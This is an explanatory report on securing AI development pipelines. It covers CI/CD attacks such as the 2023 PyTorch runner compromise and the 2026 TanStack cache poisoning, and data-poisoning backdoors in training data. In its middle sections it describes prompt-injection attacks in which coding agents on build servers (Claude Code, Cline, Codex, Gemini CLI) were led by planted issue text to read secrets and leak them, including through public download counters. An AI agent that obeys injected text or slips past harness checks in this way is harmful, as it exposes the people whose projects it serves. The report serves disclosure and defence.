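# Securing AI development pipelines: how source code, training data and model weights are protected, attacked and tested

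## What an AI development pipeline contains and how it can be attacked

An AI development pipeline is the chain of systems that turns code and data into a trained, released model. It includes the repositories that hold source code, the build servers that test it, the storage that holds training data, the clusters of specialised chips that train the model, and the services that deliver the finished model to users. The model is one or more files of learned numbers called weights. An attacker can copy the weights and run the model, or change how it behaves by altering the weights, the code or the training data.

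Most protections for a pipeline come from ordinary software security, such as rules on who may change code, tools that look for flaws in it, encrypted storage, and people hired to try to break in. These work less well for AI because much of a model's behaviour comes from data and arithmetic that nobody can read the way an engineer reads a program. People matter as much as machines to a pipeline's security, because at every stage someone has an account that can read or change what is there. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists human talent alongside algorithms, data and compute as an input to secure.

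### From the first line of code to release

Marin, a project that began at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, builds its models in public, so its pipeline is unusually easy to follow. It trained a model with about 32 billion weights on roughly 6.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the summer of 2025, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Commercial labs keep their pipelines private and have far more staff, but they also start with code and data, train a model and then release it.

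Work starts in the repository, a store of source code that records every change and its author. Each Marin experiment has a numbered discussion page on the code-hosting service GitHub and a file in the repository with the same number in its name, according to Marin's documentation. In most projects, a researcher saves work as commits, which are recorded sets of changes, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge those commits into the main version. Someone else reviews the proposal and approves or rejects it. People can bypass this review unless the main version is a protected branch, meaning that the hosting service refuses changes that break the project's rules, such as a merge without an approval.

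The build server, or runner, starts automatically when somebody opens or merges a pull request. It downloads the code, runs the tests and, for a release, builds and publishes the result. Engineers call this process continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD). To publish, the server needs secrets, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let a program or person into a system. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that CI/CD systems hold credentials for package registries, model registries and live clusters, and that a single system may publish code, export model files and deploy them. An outsider who runs code on such a machine may therefore gain control of much of the pipeline at once.

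The build server also fetches dependencies, which are outside software that a project downloads and runs as part of its own. Most come from public package registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects that AI developers use in production. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including the packages that those depend on in turn brings the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. The set covers serving and monitoring as well as training, so a single training job needs less code, but no lab reads more than a small part of the total line by line.

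Training data takes a separate route, in which crawlers and import jobs collect text and other programs filter it, remove duplicates, mix the sources in chosen proportions and cut the text into tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the Allen Institute for AI's open model family, reports a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, a mix of 6 trillion for the first stage of training, and further pools of 2 trillion and 640 billion tokens for later stages on specialised material and long documents. Engineers, annotators and outside suppliers can all handle this material, and schedulers run the import jobs unattended. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a new routing rule or retry setting in the import software can change what ends up in a dataset even when the sources and the training code stay the same.

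The next stage is the training run. According to Marin's staff guide, an existing member adds a new developer to the project on Google's cloud, and the developer can then submit jobs to a cluster from a terminal. Each job includes the developer's tokens for Hugging Face (which hosts models and datasets) and Weights & Biases (which logs experiments), if the developer has set them. In Marin's *Executor framework*, an experiment is a series of steps that pass data by writing files for the next step to read. This design suits very large files, but in any pipeline that works this way, anyone with permission to write to the storage can change what the next step trains on.

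During the run, the cluster saves checkpoints, which are files of the current weights, so that training can resume after a failure. Marin's 32-billion-weight run, which one person kept going on most days, changed many times for legitimate reasons. It moved from one generation of Google's chips to another. Around step 70,000, the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) began to spike. After several repairs failed, including rebuilding the optimizer's stored state, the team moved the weights into a slightly different architecture. A cached mathematics dataset contaminated the first attempt at the final phase, so the team cleaned the data and ran the phase again. Marin logs code versions, settings, datasets and results for every step. Without such a log, an investigator would struggle to tell these repairs from sabotage.

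Developers then usually train the base model further on examples of good answers and on human preferences. Before release, an evaluation program runs benchmarks and compares the scores with thresholds in a settings file, so anyone who can edit that file can get a bad checkpoint approved. The lab then uploads the weights to a public registry if the model is open, or copies them to the machines that serve customers if it is closed. The weights are often also quantized, which means storing them at lower precision so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that the quantized file keeps the old name although its numerical behavior differs and it can lose accuracy on some tasks. The file in service may therefore differ from the one that passed the tests, even without an attack.

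### Theft and tampering

In a theft, a copy leaves the pipeline. In tampering, something inside it changes.

Source code, training data and model weights can each be stolen or tampered with. An engineer might take the training code to a competitor, or an intruder might use someone else's password to add a line to a build script. A contractor might download the customer conversations that a lab collected for fine-tuning, or someone might add documents to the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears (this hidden behaviour is called a backdoor). An intruder might copy the final checkpoint of the weights out of storage, or replace it with a version they have trained a little further.

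Theft leaves the original unchanged, so its traces are in access logs and network traffic, and no later fix can undo it. Tampering changes the pipeline itself, but developers need a trustworthy earlier version to compare against to detect the change. If they notice in time, they can restore that version. Attackers can use a stolen secret for either theft or tampering, which makes secrets an attractive first target.

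Encryption is mainly a defence against theft. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) sorts data by whether it is at rest, in motion or in processing. Encryption at rest makes stored files unreadable to a thief who takes the disk without the key, and encryption in transit protects data crossing a network. But a training program normally needs to process readable data and weights, so encryption does not stop an intruder who controls the program, or an employee whose account is allowed to decrypt the files, from reading them. Limiting this risk requires least privilege, the practice of giving each person and program only the access that the task requires. Least privilege also limits tampering, because an account that cannot write to a dataset cannot poison it. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade such protections by how capable an attacker they withstand.

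Code signing helps detect tampering. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key approved a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed since. A valid signature doesn't show that the file should have been approved, or that the key was still held by its rightful owner. Provenance is a signed record of which repository, workflow and build server produced a file, so people can also check where the file came from.

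Other tools look for flaws before an attacker does:

- Static testing (SAST) examines code or files without running them. It suits known patterns, such as a password that someone left in the source.
- Dynamic testing (DAST) sends inputs to a running program and watches what happens. It finds faults that appear only in operation, and misses any part of the program that its inputs never reach.
- Dependency scanning compares a project's packages with public lists of known flaws and malicious releases. A package that someone corrupted an hour ago is on no list yet.

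These scanners are themselves dependencies that could be compromised, and labs often run them on the build server, where they can access its secrets. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), an Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guide that grew out of work at Dell and Ericsson, reported that there was little practical guidance on securing machine-learning pipelines with the open-source tools that developers commonly use.

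### What makes machine-learning pipelines different

Code review relies on a competent person being able to read a change and see what it does. Training data shapes a model's behaviour as code does, but there is too much of it to read. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without sleep would need about 38,000 years to read Olmo 3's 6 trillion. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from the cyber-security agencies of New Zealand and seven other countries, warns that poisoning can be hard to detect because datasets are large and complex, especially when the source itself is compromised. The usual integrity check is a checksum, or hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. A match shows only that the download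 is the same as what the publisher posted, so it cannot reveal poisoning that happened before publication. The agencies therefore put prevention ahead of detection and advise developers to quarantine outside data on isolated systems and test it there before letting it into the pipeline.

Model weights are even harder to check for tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish between symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and container images, whose behaviour a reviewer can infer from their contents, and trained artifacts, whose behaviour can't be inferred by inspection alone. Comparing two versions of a script shows which lines changed, but comparing two checkpoints shows billions of small numerical differences, which honest training also produces. Running the model reveals something about its behaviour, but a test catches a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger or something close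 to it.

Model weights and datasets are often too large for code repositories, which were designed for text files. At two bytes per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes. Weights and datasets are therefore kept in separate storage, and the repository usually holds only a path to them. Reviewers approve that path, but if somebody later replaces the file it points to, no pull request appears. Dataset-versioning tools such as DVC and lakeFS address this by pinning a reference to one fixed state of the data, provided that people use them and the training job checks the version. The joint guidance adds that organisations often keep training data in a single location for quick retrieval, which also makes it easier to steal.

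The way researchers work also makes the pipeline harder to secure. They look at data and try ideas in notebooks, which are documents that mix code, notes and results and run one piece at a time, often on a machine that already has access to the storage. A notebook cell that rewrites a dataset can run without anyone proposing or approving the change, and the repository may have no record of it. Least privilege also hinders work more here than in most software development. Someone investigating a loss spike may need to read the code, open the data, load old checkpoints and restart the job with new settings, all in one afternoon. Marin's researcher did roughly this for a summer. A larger lab can divide these powers among several people, but this slows the work.

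The last difference concerns proof. With ordinary software, an outsider who suspects the build server can build the same source again on a clean machine and compare hashes. If the build is reproducible, a mismatch reveals tampering. Training does not normally allow this, and the reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, where ⊕ means "add, then round":

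(1000 ⊕ 4) ⊕ 4 = 1000, but 1000 ⊕ (4 ⊕ 4) = 1010.

A training chip splits long sums over thousands of parallel lanes and may combine them in a different order each time, which causes tiny differences that compound over the whole run. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that if an attacker takes over a training cluster and produces a backdoored checkpoint, re-running the training recipe on clean machines won't expose the tampering. The new weights will differ from the backdoored checkpoint, but they would also have differed from one that nobody had tampered with.

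Calling training "inherently non-reproducible" now looks too strong. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the Software Engineering Institute's view that people overstate the problem. It also cites guidance from PyTorch, the widely used training framework, that careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform and release, though generally not across different chips or software versions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on the Chinese lab DeepSeek's model, claims deterministic routines for training and inference with little loss of speed, and presents them as an aid to debugging and stability.

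Repeating a training run on the same kind of machine helps its owner, but an outside auditor with other hardware needs a run that can be reproduced across different chips. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a run designed for this purpose. The researchers, working at the company Gensyn, fixed the order of every sum on every type of chip and removed other causes of rounding differences between chips. They computed random numbers from only the seed and a position, and they defined the training data as a single sequence that stays the same however many machines share it. They also publish a hash for each step, so an auditor can replay one step on an ordinary graphics card or processor and check it bit for bit. Many auditors together could cover the whole run.

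By the company's own measurements, this made training about five times slower than an optimised PyTorch version on the same six machines. That comparison excludes hashing. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, the published throughput figures imply a slowdown of about 6.7 times. The model is also small, with 1.6 billion weights trained on 400 billion tokens, and the arithmetic library that makes the replay possible is proprietary. A successful replay shows that the declared data and code produced these weights. It does not show that the data is free of poison, because training on poisoned data can be replayed just as exactly.

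For larger models, the practical evidence is mostly a record of how the model was produced. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using hashes to check the steps that give identical output each time, such as preprocessing and file conversion, so that only the training step relies on signed statements about how it ran. An attacker who controls the signing system can still produce a valid statement for a corrupted run.

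### Penetration tests, red-team exercises and the testing of answers

Testing whether these protections hold means having people try to get past them, and the terms for this testing are muddled. A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known weaknesses. In a penetration test, testers go on to exploit the weaknesses "to see how far an attacker could get", as CIS (the Center for Internet Security) puts it. According to the control catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute, testers also need demonstrable skill and work within set limits of time, resources and skills (reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense in *NIST 800-53 CA-8*). On an AI pipeline, a penetration test might give a team two weeks to find exploitable flaws in the build servers.

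In a red-team exercise, testers imitate an adversary with a specific goal. They might try to get a copy of a dummy checkpoint out of the company by any route the rules allow, while the security staff work as usual. Under NIST's definition, a *red team* demonstrates both the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders, so an exercise tests detection and response as well as preventive controls. According to the copy of the NIST catalogue at myctrl.tools, exercises can include attempts to deceive people by email, by telephone and in conversation, and can reflect real-world conditions more fully than penetration tests, which may take place mainly in a laboratory.

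In AI, "red teaming" often means writing prompts that try to draw harmful or forbidden output from a model, rather than simulating an attack on an organization's systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the term from military war games through cybersecurity to AI, and reports that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or security. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), a risk manager defined red teaming as "testing in advance to avoid AI output harmful content". A model could pass every such test while its weights were stored where half the company could read them. To discover that, a lab needs a penetration test or a security red-team exercise.

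Some practitioners would object to so firm a line between testing a model's answers and testing whether a system can be broken into. Microsoft's team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), describes its work as emulating real attacks on whole systems. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a branch of the older cyber discipline and should examine the non-AI components too. The objection is reasonable, most clearly where a model works inside the pipeline. If a coding agent reads pull requests on a build server and a tester writes one that makes the agent print a secret, the tester has broken in using the methods of answer-testing.

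## Outsiders running code on build servers: PyTorch in 2023 and AI coding agents in 2026

Open-source projects accept pull requests from anyone with an account, and the build server usually runs the proposed code before a person reads it, so that reviewers know whether it passes the tests. In 2023 two security researchers, John Stawinski and Adnan Khan, exploited this order. Starting with a typo correction, they obtained credentials that could publish altered releases of PyTorch. Projects have since begun running AI agents on their build servers too, and an agent can act on text a stranger wrote even if the stranger has proposed no code.

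### From a typo fix to PyTorch's release keys

PyTorch's developers keep its code on GitHub and test it with GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service. A project describes each automated process in a settings file called a workflow. PyTorch had more than 70 workflows in 2023, and over ten of them typically ran every hour. The machines that run workflows are called runners. PyTorch used both hosted runners, which GitHub supplies, and self-hosted runners, which a project attaches itself, often because it needs particular hardware.

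Khan had already found a dangerous misconfiguration involving self-hosted runners at GitHub, which he describes in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023). It gave him access to GitHub's internal infrastructure and secrets. He thought it very likely that he could also have used this access to insert code into the base images from which GitHub starts its hosted runners. GitHub paid him $20,000. He and Stawinski then looked for other projects with the same weakness.

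Two of GitHub's default settings made PyTorch a possible target. First, any workflow in a repository can use a self-hosted runner attached to that repository, including workflows started by a pull request from a fork (an outsider's own copy of the repository). Second, GitHub required a maintainer's approval to run an outsider's workflow only if that outsider had never contributed before. The researchers found pull requests in PyTorch's history from past contributors whose workflows had started without approval. To become past contributors themselves, they submitted a correction to a typo in a documentation file, and the maintainers merged it.

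The researchers' next pull request was a draft, so maintainers were not notified. It changed a workflow to run the researchers' program on three of PyTorch's self-hosted runners. The program installed a second copy of GitHub's runner software, connected to a private GitHub organisation that the researchers controlled. Security tools would have had little to flag, because the same software was already running on the machines and connecting to the same servers.

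The runners were persistent, meaning that PyTorch used the same machine for one job after another, so a program started by one job could keep running during later ones. GitHub gives each job a temporary token for working with the repository, and in many PyTorch jobs this token sat in a file on the runner while the job ran. Some of the tokens had extensive write permissions. The researchers waited for later jobs to run and copied one of these tokens. It would expire when its job finished, but PyTorch ran so many jobs a day that they expected to get another easily.

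The researchers used the token to delete the logs of their own runs and to add Stawinski's name to the title of the PyTorch 2.0.1 release, as proof that they could have uploaded a malicious file there. They couldn't yet get the most valuable secrets, because the workflow that used them ran on GitHub's hosted machines, and GitHub doesn't let this type of token modify workflow files. But that workflow, which ran weekly, called a script stored elsewhere in the repository, and the token could change that script on a new branch. The researchers changed it, started the workflow on their branch and received the access tokens of two PyTorch bot accounts.

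Those two tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories, many of them private, with administrator rights over several. The researchers obtained keys to the Amazon storage that held PyTorch releases in a similar way, and confirmed that they could write to it. They didn't establish who downloaded releases from there, so it is uncertain how much harm an attacker could have done with that access.

PyTorch protected its main branch with a rule requiring a second approval, but an attacker might have been able to satisfy that rule without a second person. The attacker could have used one bot's token to create a change and the other bot's token to approve it, and a third bot merged approved changes on request. The researchers did not try this, though earlier pull requests suggested that it would work. An abstract for their later talk, published by their employer Praetorian, is less tentative and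 lists adding code to the main branch among the things they could do.

Stawinski and Khan reported all this on 9 August 2023 to Meta, which handled the bounty. On 16 October Meta said it considered the issue mitigated, and the researchers replied that they disagreed. Meta paid $5,000 on 15 December, plus 10% for the delay. Earlier in the year another researcher, Marcus Young, had received $10,000 for running code on a single PyTorch runner without going on to access the secrets. It is odd that the larger demonstration earned less, especially since Stawinski and Khan had gone further partly because companies tended to respond vaguely to reports that stopped at the runner. They did better elsewhere, and Praetorian counts dozens of reports and over $250,000 in bounties across the whole campaign.

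### Why code review did not help

Review at PyTorch controlled what got merged, but the researchers' program ran when they opened the pull request, whether or not anyone would later approve the change. The researchers also rewrote the workflow in the pull request, so they chose what the runner would execute. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* treats the case as one of a class of attacks on repositories with self-hosted runners, in which code executes without approval.

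The only human decision in the sequence was to accept a typo fix, and the fix itself was correct. The maintainer had little reason to think that merging it would also let a stranger run programs on PyTorch's machines from then on. Willison (2024) suggested that GitHub make it more obvious when an approval has this effect.

The researchers' main recommendation was to change one setting so that workflows from all outside collaborators need approval, even if they have contributed before. Someone then has to review the code before it runs, rather than afterwards as PyTorch's reviewers had done. This takes work in a project with about 3,500 contributors, and it only helps if the reviewer reads the workflow files and scripts as well as the proposed feature. PyTorch declined and added other controls instead, which Stawinski and Khan did not examine closely enough to assess.

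They also advised running outsiders' code only on GitHub's hosted machines or, where a project needs its own, on isolated throwaway machines (ephemeral runners), which start clean, do one job and are then deleted. An outsider's code still runs, but it can't stay on the machine until a job with a powerful token arrives, because that job runs on a different machine. This works only if the machines share nothing that an outsider can write to. A build cache, for example, can carry altered files from one machine to the next, as it did in the TanStack attack of May 2026. The machines also all start from the same base image, so an attacker who could change that image, as Khan thought he could at GitHub, would have code on every machine from the start.

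Narrower tokens would have limited the damage further. A job that only runs tests needs only read access to the code. A bot that opens routine pull requests in one repository doesn't need access to the other 92. The job that publishes a release is harder to restrict because its credentials must allow publishing, but a project can at least keep that job away from any machine, script or branch that an outside contributor can influence.

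### Agents that read what strangers write

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software around it. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) explains that the model generates an intended action, which the harness turns into shell commands, file reads and network requests. The harness also holds the rules on what the agent may do without asking. A developer running the agent on a laptop can refuse a suspicious step, but on a build server the agent usually runs unattended, starting when someone opens a pull request or an issue (a bug report or question on the repository's public page).

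This gets around the approval setting that Stawinski and Khan recommended, because someone who opens an issue hasn't proposed any code and the workflow that starts is the project's own. The danger is prompt injection, which means putting text in a model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator.

Anthropic publishes a workflow, Claude Code GitHub Actions, that runs its coding agent on a project's build server. In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reports how an outsider could have used it to take over a repository. RyotaK found that by default the workflow could read and write code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. Anthropic knew that it was risky to combine this much access with untrusted text, so the workflow was meant to start only for people with write access to the repository.

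The check let through all GitHub Apps, which are programs that act on GitHub under their own accounts, apparently on the assumption that an administrator had installed them. But anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue on any public repository, even one where it isn't installed. Only one of the workflow's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a human.

An attacker could therefore use an app to put text in front of the agent. RyotaK wrote an issue that looked like an error message, so that Claude Code would treat it as a failure to read the issue's description and try to recover by running the commands inside it. The harness allowed certain reading commands without approval, and these could reach the secrets that the workflow had loaded. The agent also had permission to edit issues because its job was to sort them, so it could write the secrets into the public issue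 for the attacker to collect. The secrets included credentials that the attacker could exchange, through Anthropic's servers, for a token with write access to the repository.

Anthropic ran a similar workflow on the repository that contains the action's own source code. A successful attack there could have delivered malicious code to every project that used the action, including Anthropic's other repositories. RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January by refusing apps by default. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic continued to harden the action through the spring, and the fixes are in version 1.0.94. Anthropic rated the problems 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale, and paid a total of $4,800.

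RyotaK also found an attack that didn't need an app. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, which many projects had copied, used a setting that let anyone start the agent. The documentation called this setting risky and advised it only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as permission only to edit issues, but even that permission was enough for the attack. When it finished, the agent posted a summary on a public page, and an attacker could trick it into including a token there. The attacker could then wait for a trusted user to open an issue asking Claude for help, and use the token to rewrite the issue before the agent fetched it. The agent would treat the new text as trusted because a trusted user had opened the issue.

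This is close to what happened at PyTorch. GitHub checked that an account had contributed before, and Anthropic's workflow checked that an issue came from someone with write access. Both checks covered who had started something, and the attacker changed its contents. Anthropic responded by making the agent ignore any issue or comment edited after the workflow starts. It also turned off the public summary, removed secrets from the programs the agent launches, and filtered calls to a GitHub command that could send data to outside addresses.

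RyotaK still advises against letting strangers start the agent, even with few permissions. He had by then reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system. He also points out that the workflow needs a key to Anthropic's paid service to run. This makes it hard to keep every secret from an agent that reads strangers' text. Projects can give the agent a key with a low spending limit, or keep the key in a separate program that makes the agent's requests.

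Attackers have exploited this kind of mistake at Cline, an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to sort issues. Khan reports in *Clinejection* that until 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could have used the agent to reach the credentials for Cline's production releases, which go to millions of developers. RyotaK dates the exploitation to 17 February, about a week after that period ended. The delay may have been possible because removing a workflow doesn't cancel credentials that have already leaked from it.

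### A flaw that needed no persuasion

Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found an older type of flaw in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which did not check the name of a branch before using it in a command. Codex works on a copy of the user's repository inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. According to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*, the container would execute instructions hidden in a branch name while it was copying the repository, when the user's GitHub token was present in readable form. The researchers also found a way to pad the name so that the user saw only a harmless part on screen.

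The flaw here was unchecked input, which web developers have dealt with for decades. The remedy is to treat a branch name as data and never as part of a command. The case is a useful comparison with Claude Code's because exploiting the flaw didn't require fooling the model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would have been just as exposed.

The token was also short-lived, which limits how long a thief can use it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that BeyondTrust automated the theft so that an attacker could use the token before it expired, and could do this to several people working on the same repository. These tokens carried broad permissions by default, so a program could do a lot with one in a few minutes. The flaw also affected code review. Mentioning Codex in a comment or pull request started a review container,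 from which an attacker could steal another kind of GitHub token.

BeyondTrust reported its findings in December 2025. OpenAI classed the flaw as critical, made initial fixes within a week and finished repairing the branch-name problem in January 2026.

### Three vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of Novee Security argued at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 that the cases so far have a common cause. He had tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own public repositories, in the configurations that the companies ship or recommend. Witts (2026) notes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore could not blame the user's settings.

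Meged broke Anthropic's workflow three times, each time after a repair. At first the harness put commands through 23 checks, but these treated one option for the version-control program git as harmless text, although it named a program to execute when the command ran. After Anthropic removed the agent's shell access, Meged extracted secrets through read commands that the harness approved automatically. His last attack used Hugging Face's public download counters. According to SC Media, the agent encoded the stolen data in its requests to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. The attacker could then read the download counts on a public page. Blocking suspicious outside addresses would not have helped much, because a machine-learning project has good reasons to contact Hugging Face.

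Google's Gemini CLI harness removed secrets from the programs the agent launched, but those programs could still read the secrets from the parent process. Google gave the finding the maximum CVSS score of 10 and redesigned the tool's trust model. OpenAI's Codex workflow made two passes over a shared workspace. An attacker could get instructions written to a file during the first pass, and the second pass, which had more privileges, loaded that file as trusted guidance. As with the persistent runner, a less privileged job could leave something behind for a more privileged one to pick up. OpenAI separated the passes into isolated jobs, which is much the same remedy as using a throwaway machine.

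The results were not equally serious. Witts writes in the opening summary that Meged stole secrets from all three vendors' repositories, but the later account of Codex describes only planted instructions. Help Net Security attributes the loss of secrets to Anthropic's pipeline. All the vendors have patched what Meged reported. The remaining risk is to projects that run old versions and projects whose own workflows repeat the pattern. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, is more cautious about the second group than some of the coverage, saying that organisations with similar automation could face comparable risks.

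Meged told Help Net Security that prompt injection "was just the delivery mechanism". The harness approved a command because it looked safe, and a later component published the output by default. The two decisions were each reasonable, but together they leaked a secret. RyotaK puts more of the emphasis on the model, warning that prompt injection remains unsolved. Both views have nearly the same implication for pipeline design. If the model may at some point follow an outsider's instructions, it is useful to ask what the harness would then let it read and where it could send that information.

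Meged also objected to paying for bypasses one at a time, because it lets a vendor consider a matter closed when the design behind it hasn't changed. He said Anthropic paid him for each finding and closed each hole properly, but he could tell from every patch where the boundary had moved and so where to look next. He preferred Google's approach of announcing a change to the trust model. The criticism is fair, though his company sells automated penetration testing, and patching a known hole within days is still better than leaving it open during a redesign.

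### What review is worth when agents write the code

Agents also write much of the code that reviewers are supposed to read. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own count, and it doesn't measure how carefully people read the changes.

It does suggest how much pressure reviewers could be under. Suppose engineers still wrote as much code by hand as before, but this was now only a fifth of the total. The same reviewers would have five times as much code to review. Engineers with capable agents probably write less by hand, so the real increase is likely smaller. Even so, review is unlikely to stay as thorough without more reviewers or more help.

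Thinner human review may matter little for catching ordinary mistakes, because automated tests catch many bugs and a second agent can read every line without getting tired. A project can check this by tracking the share of merged changes it later has to undo. If that share stays flat while agents write more of the code, thinner review isn't letting through many more of the bugs that people notice. A flat share is weaker evidence about sabotage, since nobody undoes a change that they haven't recognised as harmful.

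The other purpose is to make sure that no person or program can alter the product alone. More automation weakens this safeguard unless someone takes care to preserve it. PyTorch's bots could together have proposed, approved and merged a change. An agent that writes code and another that approves it can fail in the same way, particularly if they run on the same model and read the same poisoned issue. The reviewing agent also needs access to the repository, and an attacker could steal a token from Codex's review container, among other places. An agent's approval is therefore useful as an extra check for bugs, but it shouldn't count as the independent approval that a protected branch requires.

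Reviewers' time is better spent on the few changes that affect what runs and with which credentials, such as changes to workflow files, build scripts, token permissions and the settings that decide who can start an agent. A repository can require a named person to approve these changes and let routine ones through with less review. The approval has to come before the code runs with access to any secrets, because nobody in these cases had to get harmful code merged to reach them. The list of protected files also needs to include scripts that workflow files call. GitHub blocked attempts to change workflow files with the stolen PyTorch token, but the researchers got the bots' tokens by changing a script that one of those files called.

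## Malware with valid provenance: the TanStack attack, OpenAI and Mistral, May 2026

The researchers who broke into PyTorch spent much of their effort looking for stored credentials, because PyTorch's build servers needed them to publish releases. Many projects no longer store a publishing credential. Instead, the package registry verifies the identity of the project's build server and lets it publish for a short time. On 11 May 2026 an attacker exploited this arrangement to publish malware under the name of TanStack, a collection of free tools for building web interfaces. The malicious packages carried valid provenance, and the attack later reached OpenAI and the French AI company Mistral.

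### How a release should reach its users

Code signing is the oldest of the protections involved. A software company signs each release with a private key, and a certificate links the matching public key to the company's name. A Mac, for example, can then check who made an app before opening it. The company has to guard the private key for years, because anyone who copies it can sign as the company. A publishing password on a build server carries a similar risk.

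Trusted publishing replaces that password with a short-lived identity token, using a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC). A maintainer first tells the registry which repository and which workflow file may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed token that names both. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) explains that PyPI then verifies this token and exchanges it for a temporary one that works only for the projects that trust that workflow. npm has offered trusted publishing to everyone since July 2025, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). In September 2025, npm's documentation stated that the tokens "cannot be extracted or reused".

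npm also generates provenance automatically when a project publishes a public package this way from a public repository. It generates none for private repositories, so a company with closed code has to keep its own records. The signature on the provenance comes from Sigstore, a public signing service that accepts the workflow's identity token as proof of who is signing. Nobody has to store a signing key, but the same token now authorises the release and also backs the record of its origin.

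How much a user can rely on provenance depends on the machine that produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework that grades this, and SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the build ran, possibly unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code |
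| L2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | In addition, runs that can't influence one another, even within one project, and a signing secret that the build's own steps can't reach | Tampering during the build |

Forging a record at L2 takes a deliberate attack, though it may be an easy one. Forging one at L3 should require exploiting a flaw in the platform that is beyond most attackers' abilities.

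### The attack of 11 May

According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attack began with a pull request from a newcomer's fork. TanStack's main test workflow needed a maintainer's approval to run on the newcomer's code, and nobody gave it, so the workflow never ran. The researchers had recommended this approval rule to PyTorch. But a second workflow, which measured how a change affected package size, used a different trigger that runs in the main repository's context and skips the approval. Although that trigger is safe for jobs such as adding labels, this workflow also built the newcomer's code, because it had to build the packages to measure them.

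The workflow's author had seen the danger and put the outsider's code in a separate job with read-only permissions. Those permissions did not cover the cache, where one job saves files so that later jobs don't have to download them again, because the runner saves the cache with its own internal credential. Workflows that run in the main repository's context share that cache.

TanStack's cache stored downloaded dependencies under a key that each job computed from the file listing them, so a matching key did not guarantee that the stored files were the right ones. At 11:29 the pull request's job saved an altered copy under the key that the release job would look for. Two minutes later the attacker reset the pull request so that it showed no changes, closed it and deleted the branch. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* counts at least eight uploads in two attempts over about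 half a day, which gave the attacker several chances to refine the altered cache.

Nearly eight hours later a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the cache and ran the malware in it. The malware read the identity token from the runner's memory and published altered packages directly to npm. It also broke the project's tests, so the job skipped its own publishing step. By then another merge had started a second release job, which published a second malicious version of each package. In all, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared between 19:20 and 19:26.

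npm's documentation had been wrong about extraction, and the method was not new. TanStack says the attacker reused a published script, complete with its attribution comment, that had served in another attack in March 2025. That was six months before the last edit to npm's page. The token's short life made little difference, because the malware used it at once, on the machine that GitHub had issued it to.

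SafeDep describes the last step differently, saying that the attacker stole a GitHub account token and published with it. TanStack's version fits better with the packages' provenance, because that provenance required the workflow's identity. The attacker may have taken both tokens.

An outside researcher posted an analysis at about 19:50. TanStack had no alert on its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. It could not unpublish most of the packages, because npm does not allow this when other packages depend on them. The maintainers instead marked them as deprecated and asked npm to remove them. They also deleted the project's caches and changed the trigger, and the next morning they turned off caching in the shared setup.

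### What the provenance proved

The provenance on the malicious packages was accurate. It recorded a GitHub-hosted runner, the TanStack/router repository and the release workflow on the main branch, and the packages had been published from there. Provenance is good at exposing an impostor who publishes from a laptop with a stolen npm password, because that person could not produce such a record.

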